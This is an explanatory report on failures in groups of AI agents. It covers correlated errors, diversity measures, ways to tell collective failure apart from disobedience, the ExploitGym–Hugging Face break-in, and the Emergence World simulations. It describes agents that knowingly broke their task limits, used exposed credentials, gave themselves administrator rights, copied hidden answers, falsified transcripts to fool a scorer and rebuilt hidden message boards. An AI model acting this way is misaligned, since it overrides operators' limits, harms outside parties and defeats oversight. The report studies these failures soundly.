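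People who worry that interacting agents lose their diversity assume that interaction makes the agents converge, and that convergence changes how they think as well as what they write. To test these assumptions, researchers need to compare an interacting group with the same agents working apart, and to know how alike the models were beforehand.

### Similar answers from models that never met

A monoculture is a group of agents that all run on the same model, or on models with the same weaknesses. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with only one crop.

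In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with a chatbot, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means the same and 0 means unrelated. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page. The models exchanged no messages, so interaction did not cause these similarities.

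A similarity score of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what two different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this comparison is too easy, because any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. They looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. The same-request pairs reported by Jiang and colleagues scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often. Models therefore seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the raw scores suggest.

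Metaphors about time show how strong the repetition can be. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found rivers in 80.5% of 750 new answers from 15 models. Of 2,150 answers from the original project, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for it. Neither team has a usable set of human answers for comparison, so the evidence shows that models resemble one another, but not that they do so more than people would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

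### Shared mistakes

Shared mistakes matter more than shared metaphors when one agent is meant to check another, and researchers can measure them against known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula for averaging estimates, three forecasts this correlated are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which would make three forecasts equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

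The human and AI figures may not be comparable, since some events surprise everyone. Two perfect forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make the same error on every toss, even if they have nothing else in common. A fair comparison would require asking people the same questions the AI systems answered.

Questions about fixed quantities avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that few people know exactly. The error correlation between different models was 0.59, so thirty estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of the correlation.

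Voting also becomes less reliable when models tend to make the same mistakes. Developers often use panels of language models to judge other models' answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, and adding judges beyond five hardly helped. The majority was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than if the judges' errors had been independent.

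In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, but a vote can also do worse than its best member because it gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, though with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses.

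*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all 67 models tested failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no method of choosing among their answers could have solved these. Such universal failures were about three times as common as the correlation between models would predict, but this estimate is rough because it rests on so few problems.

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* calls the resulting danger "monoculture collapse". An unusual input makes every agent fail at once, and the operator sees only that they agree, which looks like confirmation. The article cites a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the largest and most accurate models, which developers are most likely to use for important work.

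The word "collapse" is misleading here, because these agents may never have been diverse. Testing a single agent with the unusual input would expose the failure, so it isn't emergent.

### The Vendi score

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the way agents interact narrows their ideas. Its main measure is the Vendi score, which expresses the variety in a set as the number of completely different items that would be equally varied.

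To calculate it for n ideas, one makes a table of the similarity between every pair, with 1 for each idea's similarity to itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table, λ₁ to λₙ, add up to 1. They show how evenly the ideas spread over different directions of meaning. The score is

Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum. The table gives the result for four sets of four ideas.

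| The four ideas | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in common | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |
| Two identical pairs, with nothing in common between the pairs | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| All different, but with a similarity of 0.7 between any two | 0.775, 0.075, 0.075, 0.075 | 2.2 |

The last row resembles real data, because Schaeffer and colleagues found similarities of about 0.7 between different ideas on one subject. The effect is larger in bigger sets. Fifty different proposals with a similarity of 0.8 between any two would score only about 3.5, so a score of 3 doesn't mean that fifty proposals contain three ideas. The score is more useful for comparing sets of the same size. When five doctoral students in AI judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied, the Vendi score matched the majority's choice 87% of the time.

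### Groups that write research proposals

Chen and colleagues asked groups of agents to discuss a topic in AI research and then write one proposal. For each arrangement, they ran 50 separate groups on each of 20 topics. Most groups consisted of three agents running on DeepSeek-V3. The researchers varied the agents' roles:

- **Horizontal** groups consisted of first-year doctoral students.
- **Vertical** groups mixed senior, mid-career and junior researchers.
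- **Leader-led** groups had a senior expert who gave directions to two collaborators.
- **Interdisciplinary** groups brought together experts from different fields.
- **Naive** groups were all senior researchers, with no distinct roles.

The pooled score in the table is calculated over the proposals on all 20 topics as one set. The within-topic score is the average of the scores for each topic. DeepSeek-V3 also rated the quality of a sample of proposals out of ten.

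| Group | Pooled Vendi score | Within-topic Vendi score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 8.08 | 2.75 | 7.88 |
| Leader-led | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 |
| Vertical | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 |
| Naive | 5.57 | 3.09 or 1.66 | 7.95 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the pooled scores, which combine the variety of ideas within a topic with the differences between topics. Leader-led groups rank second on the pooled score but below both horizontal and vertical groups within topics. The naive groups cannot be ranked reliably, because the paper gives their within-topic score as 3.09 in several comparisons, while another comparison implies about 1.66. The most dependable contrast is that interdisciplinary groups produced less varied proposals than horizontal groups, since this appears on both measures. The judge nevertheless rated the interdisciplinary groups'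 proposals highest for both quality and novelty.

If 3.09 is the right figure for naive groups, a leader reduced diversity within topics by 26%. The reduction was 18% or 19% when the researchers made the models' sampling less or more random. Both kinds of group were least varied at the middle setting, although more randomness should normally produce more variety, so something else may have differed between the runs.

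The narrowing under a leader is weak evidence of emergence because some of it came from the instructions. The leader told each collaborator what to examine, and the collaborators had instructions to follow the leader. In one of the printed discussions, the leader assigned neuroimaging to one agent and its limitations and ethics to the other, and the final title combined neuroimaging with decision-making. The collaborators' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message, compared with 0.44 between later messages and the opening one in horizontal groups.

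The results on group size do not show a collapse in diversity. The average within-topic score was 3.09 for groups of three and 3.32 for groups of seven, and 17 of the 20 topics were more varied with the larger groups. Chen and colleagues report that the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. But each group writes one proposal whatever its size, and the score always describes fifty proposals, so there is no reason to expect it to grow in proportion to the number of agents. They also found that ideas spread further apart during a discussion, even as the group settled on a general direction.

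These comparisons between forms of interaction show that roles and rules can affect variety, but not whether the groups were more or less varied than agents working alone would have been. The scores also measure variety across proposals from fifty groups that never met, so they can't show whether the three members of one group still approached the problem differently after talking.

### New arguments for the same conclusion

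The Vendi score measures output diversity, the variety in what agents write. Output diversity can exist without cognitive diversity, the variety in how agents reason, and vice versa. Two agents may both report that an invoice is correct, one after adding up the items and the other after comparing it with last month's bill. Their outputs match, but the agents would miss different errors. Agents can also give very different arguments and still make the same mistake.

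*When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) tested groups of five agents for this second pattern. Each group discussed a false claim as if it were settled, for example that eating only lemons cures all cancers. After four turns, the group received a message with the correct information. A group counted as recovered if its replies contained certain expected words and a separate language model judged that it had accepted the correction.

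Some groups also received temporary instructions to disagree. When a program detected that the agents' replies had become unusually similar, it told each agent to find a different flaw in the consensus during the next turn. Other groups received the same instruction at random times. In another condition, each agent had a permanent role, such as sceptic or synthesiser. Every figure in the table is based on 310 discussions.

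| Condition | GPT-4o mini: groups that recovered | Gemini 2.5 Flash: groups that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Disagreement when replies were too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |
| Disagreement at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Permanent roles | 35.8% | Not tested |

Temporary disagreement clearly helped the GPT groups. The difference between the well-timed and random instructions was small enough to be due to chance. Groups with permanent roles did worse than groups with no intervention, which fits Zollman's argument that diversity is useful only if a group can eventually give it up.

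The same instruction made the Gemini agents' replies more varied but did not help them recover. Arman classified 160 replies that followed it. In 94% of the Gemini replies, the agent kept the false claim and gave a new justification, and in 2% it admitted that the claim was wrong. The figures for GPT were 24% and 49%. In the discussion about lemons, the Gemini agents proposed alkalinity, acidity and several other mechanisms, but each concluded that lemons cure cancer. A score based on text variety would have counted this as an improvement.

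The experiment doesn't explain why the models differed. The Gemini groups were much more committed to the false claims before the correction arrived, so correcting them required a larger change. GPT-4o mini also served as the main judge, but Gemini groups still showed no benefit when a Gemini model judged a sample. Arman points out that the instruction may have helped GPT agents by inviting them to reconsider, in which case the greater variety of their replies was only a side effect. The experiment tested only two small, inexpensive models, so it can't show how newer and stronger ones would respond.

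### Whether the loss is permanent

There is good evidence, including Bellina and colleagues' visual test, that seeing other agents' answers can make an agent's answers converge on them. But an agent that repeats the majority's answer may still be able to solve the problem in its own way if it doesn't see the others' answers.

For most current agents, any loss of diversity from interaction is reversible. A conversation changes only the text in an agent's prompt, so if the operator deletes every trace of it, the agent behaves as it did before and the group's original differences return. Copies of one model may have had few differences to begin with, apart from their roles and the randomness of sampling.

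Restoring the agents' diversity might require both separating them and deleting their notes. Separated agents that kept their notes would still read the group's earlier conclusions, and the conformity experiments showed that even agents without memory can keep one another in agreement with a majority while they remain in contact. The loss of diversity could become lasting if a developer trained a new version of the model on the group's conversations.

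Neither Chen and colleagues nor Arman tested whether diversity returns after agents stop interacting. A direct test would give the same agents the same problems in four conditions: alone throughout, in discussion, alone after a discussion with their notes kept, and alone after a discussion with their notes deleted. If the agents became more varied only after losing their notes, the notes would be the cause of their continued similarity. Each condition would need the same number of answers, since the Vendi score tends to rise with the size of the set. Recording which problems each agent gets wrong would also show whether differently worded answers contain the same mistakes.

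### Ways to preserve diversity

Mixing models can make a group's proposals more varied. When Chen and colleagues formed horizontal groups from DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the within-topic score was 3.40, compared with 2.75 for groups running only on DeepSeek-V3. The mixed groups were more varied on 19 of the 20 topics. In a smaller test on five topics, mixing models produced a gain of 34% for interdisciplinary groups but none for horizontal ones. That test used sets of 25 proposals from the mixed groups and sets of 50 from the others, which probably made the mixed groups look less varied than they were. Some of the gain from mixing may come from differences in how the three models write.

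Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the errors of judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider. Developers should therefore choose models by testing which ones fail on different questions. Gradient Institute also recommends combining language models with other kinds of checking, such as human review and fixed rules. A program that recalculates an invoice may have bugs, but a persuasive covering letter is unlikely to make it accept a wrong total.

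Chen and colleagues recommend having agents write separately before they discuss, a method known as the nominal group technique, but the evidence for it is mixed. Discussions that began this way had the most varied ideas at the start, but their final proposals did not have the same advantage in within-topic scores.

| Groups | Separate first drafts | Full visibility from the start |
|---|---|---|
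| DeepSeek-V3, naive | 2.67 | 3.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3, horizontal | 2.20 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.1, interdisciplinary | 2.53 | 2.82 |

The naive groups with separate drafts were less varied on all 20 topics, and the difference for horizontal groups could be due to chance. For GPT-5.1, separate drafts did much better than the standard form of discussion, which scored 1.66, but still worse than full visibility. These results contradict the paper's claim that separate drafts consistently produce more diversity.

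Separate drafts can still be useful. The scores are for proposals that the agents wrote after several rounds of discussion, when much of the early variety may already have been lost. An operator who wants a range of options can save the first drafts.

The evidence that reducing contact between agents preserves diversity is even weaker. Chen and colleagues split some groups into smaller ones, with new partners each round. Agents in these subgroups kept criticising one another for longer, but in groups running on the reasoning model o1-mini, the proposals became less varied. The agents' roles also differed between some conditions, so the researchers treat the comparison as illustrative.

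Changing the prompt is easier than any of these measures. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for metaphors, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased output diversity on most measures. The most effective ones reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. A better prompt may therefore make a model's most common idea less dominant without adding many new ones.

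Developers can compare these remedies by measuring the errors that matter to them. For software reviewers, they could plant known bugs in a program and count how many the whole group misses. If the group misses fewer bugs after one of three identical reviewers is replaced with a weaker but different model, the change has added useful diversity, even if all three write their reports in the same style.

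## How collective failures differ from an agent disobeying instructions

Sometimes a team of reviewing agents lets a bug through because one of them ignored its instructions. At other times, every reviewer follows its instructions and the bug gets through because of how they work together. A failure can also involve both, as in July 2026, when hundreds of agents being tested at one company broke into another company's systems.

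### What counts as breaking an instruction

An agent fails to follow instructions when it does something they forbid or omits something they require. This failure need not be harmful. An agent that refuses an order to send spam is disobeying, although refusing may be the better choice. An agent can also cause harm without disobeying, for example by ruining a customer's business in a way its instructions do not cover.

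An agent's prompt contains its peers' messages as well as its instructions, so an investigator has to decide which text counts as instructions. Here, instructions are what the operator wrote, plus orders from anyone the operator put in charge, such as a supervisor agent. An agent disobeys its instructions if it acts on a message from any other peer announcing that the rules have changed.

An agent that doesn't meet a requirement has not failed, in the sense used here, if no permitted action would have met it. For example, an agent told to use only its own computer does not fail by leaving a file unopened if the file isn't there. It would fail if it took a copy from somebody else's computer.

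The definition works best for specific rules like "delete nothing", where two people reading the same record would agree on whether the agent broke the rule. It works less well for vague rules like "act responsibly".

### Four kinds of failure

Whether an agent broke an instruction is a separate question from whether the outcome needed interaction. All four combinations of answers are possible.

| | The outcome would occur without interaction | The outcome needs interaction |
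|---|---|---|
| No agent broke an instruction | A hundred copies of a recruitment agent, each working alone, mark down applicants who took parental leave. Their instructions don't mention leave. | Three selling agents, told only to maximise profit, keep prices high because each expects the others to match a cut. |
| At least one agent broke an instruction | An agent told never to delete files deletes some to free up space. | One of five reviewing agents misses a bug. The other four, told to judge independently, copy its verdict, although most would have caught the bug alone. |

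Like the shared wrong answer discussed earlier, the recruitment agents' bias is widespread but not emergent, because a test of one copy would reveal it. It is easy to mistake for a collective failure because a hundred identical decisions look coordinated.

A rare failure is more likely to occur at least once when more agents are running. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would break a certain rule. A test of 100 agents has about a 1% chance of revealing this. If the operator then runs 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one breaks the rule is about 86%. Isolated agents would probably commit a few violations at most, but if the agents can exchange messages, one rule-breaker's discovery can reach all the others.

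### Three tests

An investigator can place a failure in the table by testing an agent alone in the same situation, replacing one agent with a compliant one, and checking whether changing the agents or changing how they interact prevents the failure.

| Failure | One agent in isolation | One rule-breaker replaced | Changes that remove the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased recruitment | Shows the same bias | There is no rule-breaker | A different model or better instructions |
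| Deleted files | Deletes the files | The files survive | An agent that obeys |
| High prices | Depends on how the tester sets up the market | There is no rule-breaker | An instruction to price near cost, or possibly hiding rivals' prices |
| Copied verdict | Usually catches the bug | The bug still gets through | Reviewers that obey, or hiding verdicts until all have voted |

Testing a selling agent alone can mislead because removing its rivals changes its situation. It becomes a monopolist and may charge even more than before, so a tester might conclude that the high prices had nothing to do with interaction. A better test would give the agent simulated rivals that price near cost and don't react to what it charges.

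Testing an agent alone can also miss a failure that needs more time than one agent has, needs several agents, or appears only once in thousands of runs. It also doesn't show where a habit came from. An agent may break a rule when alone because it learned to do so earlier, while interacting with others.

Replacing agents one at a time can make it seem that none of them affected the outcome. If three approvals are enough to accept the program, replacing any one of the four copying reviewers with an honest one still leaves four approvals, and the bug gets through. Replacing all four together would probably stop the bug. A second attempt by the first reviewer would probably stop it too, although that reviewer made an honest mistake and broke no instruction. The test therefore identifies the agents whose actions decided the outcome, who may not be the ones that disobeyed.

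For an operator looking for a remedy, the most useful test is to compare the effect of changing the agents with the effect of changing how they interact. The test often fails to identify a single cause, because either change may stop the failure. The result also holds only if the change lasts, and agents that lose one way of communicating may find another.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI described the incident in a technical report in August 2026. A second account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), is by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

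In the ExploitGym test, each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate closed environments. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw, but some of the flaws cannot be exploited in the way the test requires. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model.

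On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in an internal software library they all used. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had a general way to produce the hidden strings without doing the tasks.

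The agents could have submitted these strings and passed. But they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents searching for information about the scorer, and for other agents' solutions, turned to Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack.

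#### What individual agents did

Many of the agents knowingly broke their instructions. They were supposed to use one flaw but looked for ways around that restriction. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Individual agents had behaved similarly before. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get around a block on web pages it needed. On 13 May, another searched for a missing file using a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed online. In other training tasks, one agent copied a hidden reference answer and another gave itself administrator rights, and the training process rewarded both. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model in the incident.

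#### What communication added

Agents shared their discoveries through messages, and others acted on them. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, another confirmed it, and hundreds stopped what they were doing to join in. A third agent then gained deeper access and began assigning work to others.

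Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, some only briefly. This rate may not apply to OpenAI's agents in general, because the agents on the board had mostly gone looking for a way to cheat, and METR did not study the much larger number that never found the board.

A lone agent could not have done some of the group's work. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see what the scorer does next. On the board, agents near the end of their time agreed to submit and arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others afterwards. Some put their own tasks at risk in experiments that could help only the group, occasionally after heavy pressure from agents recruiting volunteers.

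METR judges that a single agent of similar ability, even one running for a very long time, would probably not have reached several of the group's results. METR does not list the break-in at Hugging Face among these results. A lone agent might have managed the first stage of the break-in, since one agent found both the credentials and the first way in. The speed and extent of what followed depended much more on communication between agents.

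METR also had a language model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the scorer, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help peers. Most therefore seem to have joined because the discovery looked useful for their own goal, rather than to follow a majority for its own sake. These figures are rough because METR did not check the classifications in detail, and the model it used for its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the incident.

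Communication occasionally restrained the agents. One asked the board whether it could email a real person to request access to data. Another objected that this would amount to manipulating someone outside the test, and the first agent dropped the idea.

In the records, agents interfered with one another's work, complained about it and vetoed one another's plans. One refused to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious. This doesn't fit well with a comparison in CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"*, where the safety researcher Krueger likens such a group to a bee colony, which he says may be better viewed as a single mind. If the agents were a single mind, one agent's disobedience would be no different from the group's conduct.

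The psychologist Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents resembled a tribe with its own norms and institutions. This comparison explains the vetoes better. Morris also writes that the behaviour emerged spontaneously, but OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool and believes the improvised channels grew out of that training.

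#### Applying the tests

METR could not isolate an agent running on the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn that model even from its own researchers. The events of May suggest that such an agent would have tried to cheat. Even in isolation, its behaviour might partly have come from earlier contact with other agents, since the model was in training while they were using improvised message boards.

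Replacing a single agent would probably have made no difference. The attack went ahead without the agent that refused. If the founder of the main board had kept to its task, the others could have used a smaller board that was already running five hours earlier.

Changing the agents might have helped a great deal. In an evaluation that OpenAI designed after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. This is OpenAI's own figure. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough for a very large group. If one agent in 100 would otherwise misbehave, the reduction would still leave two misbehaving in a group of 20,000.

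Partly changing how the agents interacted had already failed. After agents took control of the software library, OpenAI replaced it on 6 July, and the replacement erased an earlier message board. Two days later, agents had built new message boards. Completely isolating the agents from one another would have prevented the joint attack, but individual agents could still have cheated.

The tasks also mattered, which a tester who varied only the agents and their interaction would miss. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Removing them might have prevented most of the trouble.

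The incident belongs in the bottom right of the table of failures, because agents disobeyed their instructions and had to interact to carry out an attack on this scale. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. The combination may have been unusual, but none of its parts was new in July, and agents had used improvised boards since May.

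### Emergence World

If badly behaved agents can lead well-behaved ones to break rules, testing agents only among copies of themselves will make them look safer than they are. Emergence, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, reported such a case from a simulation called Emergence World. The company put ten agents in each of five simulated worlds for 15 days, with rules against theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Verdict, a business news site, reported the results.

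| Agents in the world | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No recorded violence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes, and all ten agents dead within four days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 111 arsons and 507 physical conflicts |
| GPT-5-mini | No functioning society |
| A mixture of models | Claude agents committed theft and intimidation |

Akkil, who created the worlds, told Shaastra, a science magazine, that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crimes spread in the same way. This is a plausible explanation of the Claude agents' behaviour, but an agent that has lost its supplies to a thief may also steal because it needs more, without imitating anyone. A shortage that affected everyone could also cause several thefts close together.

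The study ran each world only once. If Claude agents broke the rules in half of all worlds, regardless of which other agents were present, a single pair of runs would still show rule-breaking in the mixed world but not in the Claude-only world a quarter of the time. Four runs of each would be far more convincing. If Claude agents stole in four of the eight worlds, all four would be mixed worlds by chance only once in 70 times. Putting Claude agents among simulated thieves, with and without a shortage, would help show whether they steal out of imitation or need.

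Emergence also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief executive, Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards within models could keep such systems predictable, and recommended a separate layer of mathematically verified controls. Yet the company's own results depended heavily on the choice of model. Under the same rules, one model's agents had no recorded violence, while another's were all dead within four days.

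*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes a second simulation, which used seven worlds over 16 days and exposed the agents to fraud and misinformation. According to the company, agents gave in to social pressure and accepted false information from one another without checking it. Each world again had a different set of agents, so the differences between worlds could still be due to chance.

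### Whether safe agents make a safe group

People often say that safe agents do not necessarily make a safe group, or, as *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) puts it, "alignment of parts does not entail alignment of the whole". This is logically correct if "safe" means safe in isolation. The pair of agents that together published a password is an example.

Bisconti and colleagues also make the stronger claim that even perfectly aligning each agent cannot prevent failure when feedback, the network and collective incentives dominate. Their paper is conceptual, and they leave experimental tests of their framework to later work.

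Whether the claim that safe agents can form an unsafe group is true depends on what "safe" means. If a safe agent is one that has passed tests on its own, some groups of safe agents will probably be unsafe. If a safe agent is one that behaves well whatever other agents do, a Claude agent that steals when others do was never safe, and the earlier test was too narrow to reveal it. The Hugging Face incident is poor evidence for the claim under either definition, since many of the agents involved were breaking rules individually and OpenAI had switched off their safeguards.

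Better evidence comes from cases where no agent does anything forbidden. Groups in the naming game settled on words that their members did not favour, but this harmed nobody. Pricing agents have kept prices high, which harms customers, although a plain instruction might have prevented it.

Making individual agents safer is still useful, and the slogan does not imply otherwise. If a joint failure can start only when one agent breaks a rule, lowering each agent's chance of doing so from one in 10,000 to one in a million reduces the chance of at least one violation among 20,000 agents from 86% to 2%. But this does not prevent failures in which every agent obeys the rules.

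### Would a truly aligned agent refuse?

Someone who thinks that alignment is enough can object that these agents were not truly aligned, because an aligned agent would consider its effect on the group. It would refuse to copy a verdict, since that defeats the purpose of having five reviewers, and it would refuse to post a credential, since hundreds of others might then use it.

The objection is fair for many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They could read the board, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Other agents know much less. An agent that sends a password to a colleague can't foresee the leak if it doesn't know what the colleague does with the messages it receives. An agent that refused to act whenever it was unsure of the consequences would be of little use.

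Foresight and good intentions also don't guarantee coordination. Suppose two delivery agents each carry one load of medicine, and both want each of two clinics to receive one. They can't communicate, and nothing distinguishes the clinics. If each agent chooses at random, both go to the same clinic half the time. Assigning the agents different clinics in advance would solve the problem, but improving their values wouldn't, because both already want the right outcome.

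An agent that refuses to join a harmful project usually can't stop the others, but it may be able to tell a person. A search of METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting people, and none that did. Some treated reporting as outside their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Operators could address both problems by giving agents a reporting channel and telling them to use it.

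An agent that shows restraint alone can end up worse off. In the shared-server game, five agents that all request 8 units receive 2 each. If one lowers its request to the fair share of 4, it receives about 1.2 and the others about 2.5 each. Its owner bears that loss and may switch to a less scrupulous agent. In other settings, restraint can benefit the agent. A seller that undercuts its rivals instead of helping to keep prices high earns more, at least until they respond.

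### Who can be held responsible

An agent can't pay compensation or lose its job, so responsibility has to rest with people and organisations. A reasonable way to divide it is by who could have foreseen and prevented the outcome. For the biased recruitment agents, that would be the developer of the model and the employer that used it without checking. For the copied verdict, it would include whoever let the reviewers see one another's answers.

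By this standard, OpenAI bears most of the responsibility for the Hugging Face incident. The attack would still have gone ahead if any one of the 700 agents had been removed, but OpenAI ran all of them. It also chose the test, provided the shared software library and switched off the safeguards. Other parties made the attack easier, but none of them decided to run the test. Users had left credentials exposed, and the library and Hugging Face's own systems had security flaws.

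OpenAI also had warnings, which its technical report sets out:

- On 26 May, or close to it, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run. The people on call advised that it did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of the software library. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

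Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

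Responsibility is harder to assign when no single company controls all the agents. Dey, who heads Emergence in India, told Shaastra that even agents inside one business may come from different organisations. If the pricing agents of three competing shops keep prices high, each shop may be able to say truthfully that its agent broke no instruction and could not have kept prices up alone. A regulator, or a marketplace all three use, may be the only party able to change how the agents interact.

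Such a body would need reliable records. One company supplied METR with transcripts from most of the agents on the board, but the analysis still took six days and about $400,000 worth of model use. Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. If the agents had belonged to several companies, investigators would have had to obtain and match each company's records before establishing which agent had done what.

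## How a collective outcome could cause severe harm

Most of the group failures described so far ended in nothing worse than an odd convention, a high price or a wrong verdict. People who fear much greater damage, such as a failure of the electricity supply or an unintended military escalation, rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Many AI agents act in the same critical systems.
2. Their actions are coupled, meaning that what one agent does changes what others do.
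3. The resulting harm spreads faster than anyone can correct it.
4. No operator sees or controls the whole.

If all four premises are true, a group could do great damage even though every agent in it had passed its tests. The coupling must also be harmful, and often it isn't. For example, the coupling between a thermostat and a heater keeps a room at a steady temperature. So the premises show at most that severe harm is possible. How likely it is depends on how far each premise holds.

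### Failure modes and risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) provides the most widely used classification of what can go wrong. It distinguishes three failure modes by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Agents with the same goal fail to cooperate | Two delivery agents take their medicine to the same clinic |
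| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | Five agents overload the server they share |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where people want them to compete | Three sellers keep their prices high |

They then list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Four of them are private information, competitive selection, difficulty in making credible promises, and new openings for attackers. The other three bear most directly on emergence:

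- **Network effects.** A small change in the agents or their connections can greatly change what the group does. One agent's error may travel to others, or similar agents may all fail together.
- **Destabilising dynamics.** Agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops, endless cycles or sudden shifts.
- **Emergent agency.** Harmless systems can acquire new capabilities or goals when someone combines them.

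The classification lists possibilities without estimating how likely each one is. It also has no obvious place for a group that gets stuck on an unsafe option because each agent follows the majority. Those agents coordinate successfully, and nobody wanted them to compete.

### How many agents act in critical systems

In 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare and often tightly controlled, as in automated warehouses. They said some groups already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders, and they expected similar uses in energy and transport.

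Groups have since become much larger. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a famous mathematical problem in September 2026. But one company ran all the agents, and they weren't operating critical infrastructure. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* urges defence establishments to act before swarms of agents enter chains of command, which implies that they haven't yet. The first premise is therefore well supported for software and parts of finance, but mostly a forecast for power grids and weapons.

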